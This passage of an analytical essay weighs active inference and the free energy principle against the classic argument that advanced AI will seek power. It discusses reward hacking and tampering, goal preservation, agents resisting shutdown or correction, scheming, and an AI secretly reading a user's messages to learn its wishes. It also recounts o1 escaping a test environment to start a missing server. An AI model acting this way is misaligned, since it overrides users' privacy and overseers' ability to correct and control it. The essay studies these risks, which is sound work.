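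Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and said that set points are necessary for safety but not sufficient. But he argued that making the copy would have drawbacks for the original agent, which would be responsible for whatever the copy did. He also said that a properly built copy would stop adding to the walls once they began to harm the original's other objectives. His answer assumes that the designers included objectives that a fortress would harm, and that the agent builds its copy properly, even though the point of making the copy was to leave something out. Another commenter liked the design for AI of roughly human ability that can't make large numbers of copies of itself.

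### Curiosity about people

Information gain is the part of expected free energy that has no counterpart in a plain reward function. In their white paper, Friston and colleagues use it to predict that a truly intelligent generative AI would become curious about us. Someone using an image generator types a prompt, looks at the results and keeps the best one. The user's taste is a hidden cause of what the system will observe next, so a self-evidencing system would try to learn about it. Friston and colleagues write that we will be closer to genuine intelligence when AI takes the initiative to ask us questions. In the interview with Parton, Friston named curiosity as the trait that engineers should try hardest to build into intelligent agents.

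The white paper presents this mainly as a sign of intelligence, but it could also make an agent safer. An agent that knows it is unsure what people want has a reason to ask before doing something drastic. Suppose an assistant thinks its user is equally likely to want some old files deleted or kept. A clear and honest answer would give the assistant ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information, which it would miss if it guessed and never checked.

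However, deleting the files and watching the user's reaction would be just as informative as asking. Asking is better because the assistant prefers not to upset the user, and the designer or the training has to supply that preference. Information gain can even favor the more intrusive method. If the user's answers are right only 80 percent of the time, asking gains 0.19, while secretly reading the user's messages might settle the matter and gain the full 0.69. The assistant will then read the messages unless its preferences count against doing so by more than the difference of 0.50.

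Curiosity also fades as the agent learns. Once it is confident about what people want, it expects almost no information gain from asking, even if it is wrong. An agent can also be very interested in what people want without intending to give it to them, just as a poker player studies the other players in order to beat them.

Theoretical results in *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) give further reasons for caution. The paper sets out conditions under which agents that minimize expected free energy both learn the truth and make good decisions in the long run. These conditions depend partly on how much weight the agent gives to curiosity. Too much leads to unnecessary exploration, and a poor match between the agent's working preferences and the real task can make its decisions worse. According to the paper, users should not treat its guarantees as "blanket safety assurances".

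*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) classifies instrumental goals by whether they can be described as curiosity, as empowerment (roughly, an agent's ability to influence future events), or as both. Self-preservation counts as both, and recursive self-improvement as one or the other. The paper found no instrumental goal outside these two categories. Fitting a description is weak evidence about how any particular agent would behave, but the classification gives a reason to doubt that curiosity is an alternative to instrumental convergence. Curiosity may be one of its causes, since an agent that wants to find things out can use better instruments and more computers.

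### A network or a single ruler

The white paper predicts that superintelligence will emerge collectively, from a network in which humans take part, whereas Bostrom's case for danger is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. According to the white paper, popular accounts mistakenly depict advanced AI as a single superhuman individual, even though intelligence in nature is nearly always collective. Brains are made up of neurons, and slime molds and schools of fish solve problems together that their members can't solve alone.

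Friston and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a person locked in a large dark room, who feels a tail, several legs and finally a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant in there. Six friends spread around the room could reach this conclusion much faster by calling out what they feel, but only if they share part of a generative model, including the same idea of a trunk and a word for it. Friston and colleagues argue that agents that interact will come to share a model, because other agents are a large part of what each of them has to predict, and agents that can predict each other face less surprise. Asked in *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies* how his principle applies to a whole society, Friston described self-organization that is "both distributed and federated".

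The white paper also gives a reason to expect the network to protect its members. People have had different experiences, so each knows something that nobody else does, and a network of replaceable copies would lose this variety. The paper therefore says the network must safeguard people's individuality "for architectural reasons" as well as ethical ones. The timetable in the 2024 revision allowed eight years for this final stage.

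They are less confident in their short section on ethics. They mention the problem of aligning AI with human values, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, but don't discuss the paperclip maximizer or instrumental convergence. Instead, they treat alignment as a matter of sympathy, meaning agents' ability to share parts of their models and take one another's perspective. But they warn that a network of such agents could settle into undesirable equilibria, such as one that eliminates healthy differences of perspective or one that resembles the relationship between predators and prey. They write that designers must counterbalance "potential abuses of power" and that their approach does not remove the danger of biased AI in societies that already have hierarchies. They say technical measures won't be enough and that regulation and new social norms will probably be necessary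 too.

The warning about predators points to the weakest step in the argument, because agents can share a model of the world without sharing preferences about it. A lynx and a hare each do better by predicting the other, but a lynx that predicts hares very well eats more of them. A collective isn't necessarily gentle, either. The white paper describes a human being as a collective of cells, so a network of AI systems could act toward people much as a single ruler would.

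One of the white paper's co-authors, Mahault Albarracin, has since helped to test this step. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had pairs of simulated agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The agents chose their moves by the score

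G = (1 − λ) × G(self) + λ × G(other)

where G(self) and G(other) are the expected payoffs of the agent and its partner, with a minus sign so that lower is better. The researchers set λ, the weight on the partner's payoff, by hand. Some agents also learned about their partner's habits as they played, and gave some value to finding out more.

Over 100 rounds, pairs of agents with λ = 0 practically never cooperated with each other, whether or not they learned about their partners. Pairs that learned in the same way but had λ = 0.6 cooperated with each other in 95 percent of rounds. Better prediction made no difference at λ = 0 because defecting in a single round always gains an agent 1 + q points, where q is the probability that its partner will cooperate. Cooperating gives the partner an extra 4 − q. Leaving aside the value of information and some randomness in the agents' choices, an agent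 cooperates when λ is greater than (1 + q)/5. This threshold is between 0.2 and 0.4, so an agent with λ = 0 is always below it, however well it understands its partner.

The agents in that comparison looked only one round ahead. In another experiment, agents with λ = 0.3 played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. Looking two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agents' cooperation rate from 47 to 95 percent, because cooperating now would lead their partner to cooperate later. So understanding a partner can lead to cooperation without much concern for them, if the partner can return favors and punish betrayal. People might not be able to do either to an AI much more capable than they are. They would then be relying on the AI's concern for them, λ. Concern also has a drawback, since agents with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with selfish partners that defected,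 and scored almost five points a round less than those partners.

Albarracin and colleagues point out that any system that separates predicting its partner from valuing the partner's payoff should give the same result. Active inference lets the designer combine both with the value of information in a single score. Their paper treats alignment as a problem of social interaction and does not discuss Omohundro and Bostrom's argument.

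Friston has also expressed doubts about connecting everything to everything. He told Parton that the most likely route to dystopia is the loss of the boundaries between individuals. Individuals exist because most things don't affect them directly, and he feared that globalization and the ability to communicate with anybody were eroding this separation. The white paper also favors sparse connections within intelligent systems, but it expects superintelligence to come from "dense interactions between agents". These positions are compatible only if a network can be dense enough to become superintelligent while staying sparse enough for its members to remain individuals.

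### Agents that can die

If caring about others doesn't follow from understanding them, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that it could come from being mortal. Their group includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and Alex Kiefer, another co-author of the white paper. They develop the proposal in terms of reinforcement learning and mention minimizing free energy as one of several alternative objectives, so the proposal is related to active inference but doesn't follow directly from it.

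Unlike a chess program, which is outside the game it plays, a robot in the physical world is part of its environment. That environment can damage its sensors, its motors and even the machinery that chooses its actions, sometimes permanently. The researchers define a terminal state as one from which, as far as the agent is concerned, no action leads anywhere else. An agent that tries to keep going has to avoid such states, and a good general way to do so is to keep many different futures within reach. The ability to reach different futures is called empowerment, and it is zero in a terminal state.

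Other agents can increase or reduce the number of futures an agent can reach. A robot might be able to reach four rooms alone, and eight when a partner holds the doors. In the simplest case, where each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, so the partner raises it from 1.39 to 2.08. A robot that understands this has a reason to keep its partner in good condition. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent made of vulnerable parts has no fixed boundary between itself and the world, so it may come to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself and look after the partner for that reason.

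Active inference researchers also expect mortal agents to be cautious. Smashing a glass jar is much harder to undo than taking off its lid, and an agent that has learned such differences from experience would avoid irreversible gambles with high potential rewards. The researchers consider these gambles the most dangerous kind of action for a powerful AI.

It is doubtful that needing others would lead an agent to care about them. The robot loses its reason to protect its partner if it gets a device that opens doors, and a partner forced to hold the doors is as useful as a willing one. The researchers limit their claim about cooperation to "sufficiently interdependent" settings, and a superintelligence might not depend on people for long. The argument about caution has a similar gap, because an agent that counts only its own possible futures might have more of them after killing someone, even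 though killing is irreversible.

The experiments they cite suggest that care needs a more direct source. In one, two agents each had to keep their internal variables near set points to survive. An agent that could observe its partner's condition helped only when the partner's deviation from its set points also counted in the agent's own drive. In another, an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a simulated pet could move around more, without having been given an explicit goal of helping. It did this when its representation of the world included the pet's states. Because the agent was built to keep as many future states and actions open as possible, the pet's freedom then added to its own score. Both results resemble what Albarracin and her colleagues found with λ.

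Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected, which is one of the main worries in the classic argument, though they do not set out that argument. Omohundro's chess robot would try to stay on only so that it could play chess, whereas designers would deliberately give this agent a drive to survive. The researchers reply that an agent with the power to reshape the world but no stake in it may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. That depends on the agents remaining vulnerable. By the researchers' own account, greater empowerment can make an agent less vulnerable, so an agent that successfully pursued it would gradually lose the vulnerability that was supposed to make it care.

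## Kiefer's argument that software agents have no motives of their own

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect a robot that can die to take more care than a program with nothing to lose. Their co-author Alex Kiefer goes further in *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), arguing that an agent running as software on an ordinary digital computer has no motives at all, however intelligent it is. He uses "deep" alignment to mean grounds for confidence that a system values anything, which he thinks we need before we can ask whether it shares our values.

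His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A motive is a source of action within the agent. In living things that source is a tendency toward higher entropy, and particular drives such as hunger are constraints that channel it.
2. An agent can draw on this tendency only if its thinking and its physics are a single process, so that random fluctuations in its material are also changes in what it believes and wants.
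3. Digital computers work by suppressing such fluctuations, so the program alone determines what a simulated agent does.
4. A software agent therefore has no motives of its own, only an encoded objective and machinery that interprets it.
5. This explains two defects. An agent that pursues an encoded reward has no reason to refrain from hacking it, and no software agent has a reason to rewrite its own basic controller.
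6. Conclusion: software can become very knowledgeable without acquiring motives to match, which makes it unlikely to turn by itself into a successful schemer.

Kiefer offers the conclusion as a matter of likelihood, and he doesn't infer from it that software is safe.

### Life as a fire

The entropy, or spread, of a probability distribution is one of the two terms in another way of writing free energy:

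F = average energy − entropy

where a state has high energy if the agent's model makes it improbable. An agent that minimizes F keeps its options as varied as it can while staying close to the states its model favors. Suppose a bird can feed at a good site, with an energy of 0, or a poorer one, with an energy of 1. If it always goes to the good site, both terms are zero and so is F. If it divides its visits evenly, F is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. F is lowest, at −0.31, when the bird makes 73 percent of its visits to the good site and the rest to the poorer one. A reward maximizer that knew which site was better would never visit the other.

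In Kiefer's account, the energies are the constraints, and they hold what an agent knows. He thinks they are easy to put into a computer because any lasting mark can serve as a sign. Desires are harder to put there because they have to generate movement.

Kiefer illustrates this with a campfire. The builder arranges the wood and supplies a spark. The arrangement shapes the fire, but once lit, the fire grows by itself. Kiefer calls life "higher-order fire" because an organism grows by multiplying cells that are each already burning fuel. He compares a digital computer to a sign with flaming letters, where the shape of the letters conveys the message and light bulbs would work just as well.

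### Cheating, and the paperclip stabilizer

Kiefer's everyday example of reward hacking is a cleaning robot that blinds its own camera. He suggests that a powerful text predictor might seize resources to ensure it receives only predictable text, or edit the memory that holds its score. In a footnote about the predictable text, he jokes, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'."

People also hack their own rewards, with drugs or with electrodes in the brain. We treat this as a disorder because a person has other things to care about, whereas a pure reward learner has no reason to do anything else. Kiefer expects reward hacking to get worse with intelligence, other things being equal, because a smarter learner has a better model of the world and of itself and so can find more ways to reach the reward signal.

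That reasoning is sound for an agent whose real aim is its reward signal, but on Turner's account of training, many trained agents won't have that aim. Being software doesn't make the cheating inevitable either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which Kiefer cites, works out when a reinforcement learner has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward. It describes design principles that remove this goal, both for tampering with the reward function itself and for tampering with the information that function receives. An agent built on those principles could still run on an ordinary computer.

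Kiefer considers the reply that the problem is giving an agent such a simple objective. An agent that pursues a narrow goal unchecked can destroy itself, as often happens in addiction, so a better design might use set points and have the agent treat its own destruction as a bad outcome. He concedes in another footnote that a "paperclip stabilizer" may be less threatening than a paperclip maximizer, because an objective with a target is more stable than one with no upper limit. He adds that an objective spread over many small computations should be at least slightly harder to hack than a single number.

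Kiefer nevertheless calls all this a digression. A living agent has to keep producing new kinds of behavior, and he doubts that any fixed formula could control one. Replacing a maximum with a set point gives the program a better formula, but the program still follows it only because the surrounding machinery makes it. Still, the digression may be the most useful part of the paper for readers worried about harm. A machine that makes about 100 paperclips and then stops, as Pihlakas proposes, is safer than one that keeps going, whether or not either has motives.

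### Controller hacking

Kiefer uses "controller hacking" to mean changing the machinery that turns an objective into action. A program that acts to raise the number in a certain memory register has a motive to write an enormous number there. But it has no motive to replace the rule "raise this number" with another, because it evaluates every option by whether the number will go up.

Kiefer argues that people do change their own controllers, for example by taking up meditation or breaking old habits, and that experimenters have lastingly weakened fears that seemed innate. He admits that people usually take up meditation for reasons they already have, but says it may change them in ways they couldn't have foreseen. He thinks entropy maximization is the only principle that explains how living things outgrow their built-in drives.

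The mathematics of self-modification partly supports Kiefer. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. Typing a command would make its utility function return the maximum value of 1 forever. Suppose the agent expects an average utility of 0.6 if it keeps playing well, and 0.1 by its present utility function if it stops trying. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will then have compares 0.6 with 1 and types the command. An agent that foresees how the change would affect its play, and judges the result by its present function, compares 0.6 with 0.1 and leaves the function alone. The paper proves that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for an agent that reasons in the second way.

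"Harmless" here means that the agent keeps its original goal, which is no comfort if the goal is bad. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also contains a proof that an agent will choose not to modify its utility function, and cites Omohundro's argument that AI systems will try to protect theirs. Bostrom also lists goal preservation as an instrumental goal, so what Kiefer presents as a limitation of software is very close to a premise of the classic argument for AI risk. An agent with no motive to change a bad goal won't correct it, and has a reason to stop people who try.

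Kiefer's claim is also too broad, because a program can have a good motive to rewrite most of itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Kiefer mentions, can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change will raise its expected utility. Kiefer allows that programs adjust their lower-level controllers, but insists that there is a level beneath these that no agent inside the simulation could rationally change.

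In a neural network, however, that level consists of rules for multiplying and adding numbers, which don't specify any goal. Any goals a trained network has are in its weights, which further training can change. The network can't change the rules of arithmetic, but a brain can't change the laws of chemistry either, and Kiefer doesn't think this prevents people from changing their desires.

### Mortal computation

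Kiefer's deeper reason for thinking that software has no motives is about hardware. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" for information processing that can't be separated from the physical device that does it. Ororbia and Friston explain in *Mortal Computation* (2023) that when such a device fails, everything it has learned is lost, as when an animal dies. Ordinary software is "immortal" because anyone can copy it to another machine.

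Ororbia and Friston argue for mortal computation largely on the grounds of energy use. In a conventional computer, moving data between the memory and the processor uses nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on it, and a device that computes inside its memory avoids most of that. They also link intelligent behavior to the effort to survive in an environment that could end the system's existence. They say only that mortal computation "may be necessary" for artificial general intelligence.

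Suppose a walker thinks there is a 0.6 chance of rain. A digital computer can store that belief as a number. It holds every bit firmly at 0 or 1 and corrects errors, so the jostling of atoms in the chip has no effect on the belief. In a thermodynamic computer, the jostling could flip a component back and forth so that it spent 60 percent of its time in one of its two states, and that proportion would be the belief. Kiefer argues that only a machine of this second kind can use the universe's general tendency toward entropy as a motive. He assumes that the brain is an analog computer and thinks it works in a similar way to a thermodynamic one.

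Active inference as a design doesn't require the hardware premise, and neither did Kiefer's own theory of motivation six months earlier. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, which he published in February 2025, treats active inference and two related theories as versions of one principle. In a footnote, he sets aside the difference between thermodynamic free energy and the purely informational kind, on the grounds that the entropy of observations is enough to drive the process. If the hardware premise is right, software built on active inference lacks motives of its own just as reinforcement learners do. Kiefer states that using the mathematics of free energy in a simulation doesn't give the simulated agent what living agents have. The agents that Albarracin and her colleagues set to play the prisoner's dilemma, for example, would have no motives, whatever value of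 λ the researchers gave them.

Work on consciousness gives the premise some support. Wiese and Friston (2021) used the free energy principle to distinguish being a conscious system from merely simulating one. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our being living organisms. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a simulation doesn't automatically have the properties of what it simulates, but argues that if a machine physically realizes the causal organization that matters, a difference in material is no reason to deny that it is conscious. Kiefer's question is about motives, however, and a system could conceivably have motives without being conscious, or the reverse.

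Two details in Kiefer's footnotes make the premise harder to accept. A colleague suggested that replacing a program's random number generator with one that draws on physical noise would be a first step toward mortal computation. Yet a good software generator and a physical one produce numbers with practically the same statistics, so the switch would not noticeably change what an agent did. Kiefer says that in living things the randomness runs through the whole system, but he doesn't say at what point adding more of it would start to change behavior.

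In the other footnote he considers whether we might be living in a computer simulation. He says his argument would survive, though he admits the irony, because we could still distinguish living beings from simulations within our simulated world. But if people in a simulated world can have real motives, then a digital computer can support real motives. At most, a software agent would need to run on a sufficiently detailed simulation of physics to have them.

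### Harm without motives

Even if Kiefer is right about hardware, software might still be able to scheme, because a scheme can succeed whether or not the schemer has real desires.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, agreed that the chatbots of the time had no agenda of their own. They described a chatbot as playing a character, and illustrated this with the game of 20 questions. If a player asks a chatbot to think of an object and later has it regenerate its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. They thought a chatbot's talk of wanting to survive was also role-play, based on human conversation and the many stories about AI that turns on people to protect itself.

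But they warned readers not to take too much comfort in this. A chatbot that can send email or use a bank account acts on the world while in character, and one playing a character desperate to survive could do at least as much harm as a person under serious threat. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about language models before any fine-tuning, and said it was unclear how well the idea of role-play would fit models trained further by reinforcement learning. Such models have since hacked rewards and schemed in tests.

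The best defense of Kiefer here is that a scheming AI would have to sustain its plot for days or weeks, and he doubts that present AI contains any coherent agent that could do so. *Artificial Id* (2026) gives this some support: in today's language-model agents, objectives, evaluation and the decision to continue or stop still come from machinery outside the model. That machinery is also software, though, and engineers can make it as persistent as they like. *Against Coercion* (2026) lists five functions that would make a digital system a genuine agent: protecting its own operation, starting actions by itself, keeping its beliefs and intentions over time, responding to reasons, and having a stable personality. None of them mentions what the system is made of. An AI that performed all five could carry out a long plot, even if Kiefer were right that it didn't care about the outcome.

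Kiefer still sees danger in systems that have no motives of their own. He writes that the most serious immediate existential risk would come from trusting systems that only appear to be coherent agents. We predict what people will do in new situations by assuming they have fairly stable values. If an AI merely resembles someone with good values, its good behavior so far is little evidence of what it will do next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises a similar worry about systems whose learned goals fit the training examples and nothing else. Kiefer also says it would be "an unmitigated disaster for life" if AI that feels and values nothing took our place.

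Kiefer doesn't think real motives would make an AI safe, either. He acknowledges that they raise worries about self-interested agents, and he urges great caution in creating complex artificial life. He considers these worries easier to address, because trying to instill good values makes sense only in something that can value. He also welcomes a trade-off between power and agency. Immortal software can grow more powerful because it is easy to copy, but in his view only mortal machines can be sophisticated agents. A mortal agent couldn't rent a server and copy itself there, as the lazy paperclip-maker in the objection to Pihlakas could. This trade-off protects people only if an AI needs motives in Kiefer's sense to be dangerous. If effective behavior is enough, developers can still create dangerous AI by scaling up digital systems.

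### What entropy favors

Kiefer also hopes that entropy can be a basis for moral conduct. He compares an agent that isn't driven toward any particular outcome to Aristotle's virtuous person, whom no single passion dominates, and to Kant's idea of acting on principle instead of inclination. He also cites Zen warnings against clinging too tightly to principles. He notes that preserving oneself above all else is what a cancer does. An agent that could take many actions and understood what they meant, but felt no deep compulsion toward any of them, would share what is wise and reflective in people.

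Some compulsions are worth having, however. Most of us would want an AI's refusal to kill people to be at least as firm as the preference for not being eaten in Friston and colleagues' example. Kiefer wants some imprecision at the highest levels of an agent's model, so that the agent isn't certain in advance about what should happen. That imprecision might keep an agent from fixating on a bad goal, but it could also weaken its commitment to a good one.

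Entropy alone doesn't even favor staying alive, as Kiefer showed in the February paper. One theory he examined there, the maximum occupancy principle, has agents seek the greatest future variety in their actions and states. Such agents avoid death in the toy worlds where researchers have tested them, because a dead agent there stays in one state forever. An agent that chooses equally among four actions has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, at each step, while a dead one has zero. But in the physical world, a dead body falls apart. If its remains could be in any of 1,000 equally likely arrangements, their entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.91. Kiefer concluded that death ought to be "attractive" to a pure entropy maximizer unless it already distinguishes itself from its surroundings. The constraint, here the boundary around the self, therefore makes life worth more to the agent than death. Anything else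 people care about needs similar protection. For example, burning down a library produces far more entropy than reading its books.

*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) uses entropy only to govern an AI's uncertainty about values. The essay proposes that the AI spread its confidence over many value systems and shift it no further than new moral evidence requires. A separate constitutional rule would guarantee a minimum level of welfare for people and other beings whose interests count, to protect them while the AI is uncertain.

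Kiefer concedes that plankton are "deeply aligned" with humans by his definition, since they are alive. He doesn't think this refutes him, but accepts that agreement about anything specific also depends on agents acting at a similar scale and, for matters such as taste or politics, on similar cultures and histories of learning. He also accepts that specific values work as constraints, just as beliefs do, and he thinks constraints are the part of a mind that digital computers can readily encode. If so, software could have the values that determine whether an AI spares people, and could just as easily have the wrong ones.

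## How alignment theorists reply

Alignment theorists have also argued for years against the idea that a capable AI must maximize a utility function. Many of these critics still expect advanced AI to be dangerous. They think the danger comes from systems that reliably steer the world toward particular outcomes, and a system can do that without a utility function.

### Steering toward outcomes

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In an interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he divided the worry about superhuman AI into two questions: why an AI would act as though it wanted anything, and why what it wanted would be bad for people. He answered the first by describing an incident from OpenAI's 2024 tests of how well its o1 model could hack into computers.

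OpenAI's o1 model had to steal secret files from several servers, but the testers had forgotten to start one of them. According to Soares, o1 found a way out of the test environment and started the server with an extra command to return the file. OpenAI had trained the model mostly on math puzzles. Soares told Mounk that it was "acting like it wanted that file", and that this "comes for free when you train the AI to solve problems".

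In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it keeps finding ways to reach it when something gets in the way. It needs neither feelings nor a ranking of all possible outcomes. An active inference researcher might say instead that o1 expected to have the file and acted until it did, but o1's behavior is the same under either description. The incident is weak evidence that o1 had a goal of its own, because the testers had told it to get the file. It is better evidence that training a system to solve problems can make it resourceful in ways its developers don't anticipate.

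The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI similarly focuses on systems that use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that outperform people at tasks that bring power. An active inference agent that chooses plans by expected free energy could fit this description. It has a model of the world and compares plans, and its prior preferences serve as objectives.

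In a LessWrong discussion about whether the case for AI risk depends on expected utility maximizers, one participant listed ways an AI could fall short of maximizing and remain just as dangerous. An AI that aimed to fill the universe with granite spheres could have all the biases that people have. It could work on the spheres for only one second in five and spend the other four making sure that nobody turned it off. It could obey an arbitrary rule against sending certain commands to its motors, or have a thousand goals as strange as making spheres. None of these would give it a reason to leave room for people.

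The list doesn't include an agent that wants a hundred spheres and then stops, which would be a different case. The reply works well against the claim that real agents are too messy to be maximizers, but less well against Pihlakas's proposal to give an AI set points, because an agent can steer very reliably toward a modest target.

*Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will* raises the related difficulty that chess programs play far better than any human and pursue victory relentlessly, yet have no preferences about anything beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot tries to stay on because it understands that it can't play when it is off, whereas a real chess program has no model of its power supply. The risk argument therefore applies only to systems that understand much more of the world than a chess program does, and whose aims give them a reason to use that understanding.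 Developers have strong commercial reasons to build such systems, since a customer who wants an agent to run a business needs one with this broader understanding.

### What the coherence arguments establish

Omohundro illustrates the traditional reason for expecting maximizers with a traveler who pays to go from city to city in a circle. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales sets out and disputes a modern version of this argument, which holds that sophisticated systems are unlikely to be exploitable in this way and so will probably behave like expected utility maximizers.

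Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed how little this conclusion says. Take any agent, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. Define its utility as

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer of a utility function that gives one point for each step spent twitching. Over ten steps it scores 10, the highest possible score, and it would score 9 if it walked on one of those steps. Nobody can exploit the robot, because it never makes a trade that its utility function counts as a loss. By the same construction, every system is a utility maximizer, including an active inference agent.

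The conclusion is more informative if utility depends only on snapshots of the world, such as which city the traveler is in. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would take that form. He also pointed out that Omohundro built goals into his definition of an AI, rather than deriving them from rationality, and then argued that the AI would turn those goals into a utility function.

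Shah made a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, the function is slightly wrong but the result is only a stubbed toe. Small mistakes become catastrophic only in functions that describe a goal, such as a mistake about whether people care that their experiences are real.

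However, he denied only that we can infer an AI has goals from its intelligence alone. He accepted that nobody would build a superintelligence that only twitched, and that an agent with an explicitly written utility function would usually pursue goals. He also set aside a separate argument, that people are especially likely to build agents with goals. He saw a research opportunity here, since it might be possible to build a capable AI without goals and so avoid the dangers that come with them.

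The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in 2023, arguing that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that an agent must either maximize expected utility or follow a strategy that is worse than some alternative. He focused on completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose a woman prefers an accounting job that pays $60,000 to the same job at $58,000, but has no preference between either of them and a job in an orchestra. She can't value all three equally, because then she wouldn't care about the $2,000, so her preferences are incomplete. It seems that someone could exploit her by getting her to swap the $60,000 job for the orchestra, and then the orchestra for the $58,000 job.

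She can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. After leaving the $60,000 accounting job, she may stay in the orchestra or take something else, but she won't take the same accounting job for less. Her preferences remain incomplete, and she never suffers a guaranteed loss. The alignment researcher John Wentworth pictured such an agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. If one member wanted money and the other wanted music, the committee would refuse both swaps.

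The top-voted answer in the LessWrong discussion was an objection to independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose someone who is very good at predicting people tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks for $50. If it lands heads, he pays $1 million, but only to people who he predicts would have paid on tails. Someone who decides only after seeing tails has nothing to gain by paying, so they keep the $50. But a person who commits beforehand to paying can expect 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50, or $499,975.

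An agent that could rewrite itself would want to be one that pays, so it would keep giving weight to the heads outcome after seeing tails. According to this answer, the arguments for independence don't apply to such an agent, because they assume that an agent stops caring about possibilities it has ruled out. Others objected that the best-known decision theories of this kind still maximize expected utility, but over whole policies instead of single actions. The answer's writer agreed but saw no reason why an agent had to maximize expected utility in this way. The writer also called utility theory a mistake, but assumed that people would probably lose control of AI before it became reflective enough for any of this to matter.

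Given these arguments, nobody can prove from an AI's competence that it will maximize anything in particular. It doesn't follow that training will produce AI systems with incomplete preferences, or that such systems would be safe. They could still plan, as the woman with three job options can plan her career, and they could still do terrible things, as a committee with vetoes can if its members agree.

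### Reward and what it leaves behind

In 2022, Turner disputed the claim that reinforcement learning will produce an AI whose aim is reward. One defense of the claim is that training selects agents that get high rewards, so it should select agents that want reward. Turner replied that the same reasoning would make having many descendants people's ultimate goal, because evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but people generally don't have that goal.

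Selecting for one thing also selects for whatever goes along with it. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, which is the only red object in every training environment. Agents that care about reward, about the goal or about red things will all do equally well, so we can't tell from their scores which kind we have. Turner added that a clever trash-collecting robot would have a reason to leave its reward button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would then put away less trash.

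Turner accepted that some agents do aim at reward, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's broader objection that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The paper asks for proofs or experiments that would show how wide that range is. The objection seems strongest for agents that plan by searching a model of the world for the highest predicted reward. Turner has since become more cautious about language models. They learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner still expects that reward won't become their main aim without deliberate training.

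Turner and Friston agree on the central point that an intelligent agent doesn't have to pursue reward. But Turner's agent still pursues something, and nobody has specified what. One of Turner's colleagues remarked that an AI might want control of the reward button even if it didn't care about reward, to prevent anyone from using the button to change its values. That would be the kind of power-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

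### Active inference as a counterexample

Roman Leventov, who has written a good deal on LessWrong about using active inference to understand AI, brought it into the discussion there. He was responding to an answer about where an AI gets its abilities. According to that answer, a language model gets most of them by imitating people, which might take it to the limits of human ability but probably not far past them. On this view, an AI would have to choose actions for their consequences to go much further, and utility maximization captures the essence of choosing that way. The classic arguments would then apply to any AI far more capable than people.

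Leventov replied that an agent can choose actions for their consequences without maximizing utility, and gave active inference as an example. The other participant was unsure how to respond. They recalled that they had once understood active inference through an equivalence to utility maximization, and asked for an explanation.

In the comment where he gave this example, Leventov also wrote that the risks of human disempowerment and dystopia "still absolutely stand". Elsewhere he warned that agents that don't maximize utility may still seek the same instrumental goals, with results as bad for people as those of a paperclip maximizer. Among the people who have brought active inference into the debate on AI risk, he is a clear example of someone who rejects the utility-maximizer picture but still considers AI dangerous.

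Other participants defended the maximizer as a theoretical tool. One said that maximizers get so much attention mainly because researchers have no good mathematics for agents that pursue goals without maximizing expected utility. Another compared studying maximizers to studying how a system behaves in the limit. These are reasonable grounds for using a simplified model, as long as nobody mistakes its most extreme behavior for a forecast. They also explain why active inference researchers can find an objection to the model decisive while people who never took the model literally find it irrelevant.

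### A principle that fits everything

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes (2023) made the same complaint about the principle itself. He was writing about brains and control systems, not AI risk, but his argument applies to any prediction drawn from the principle alone.

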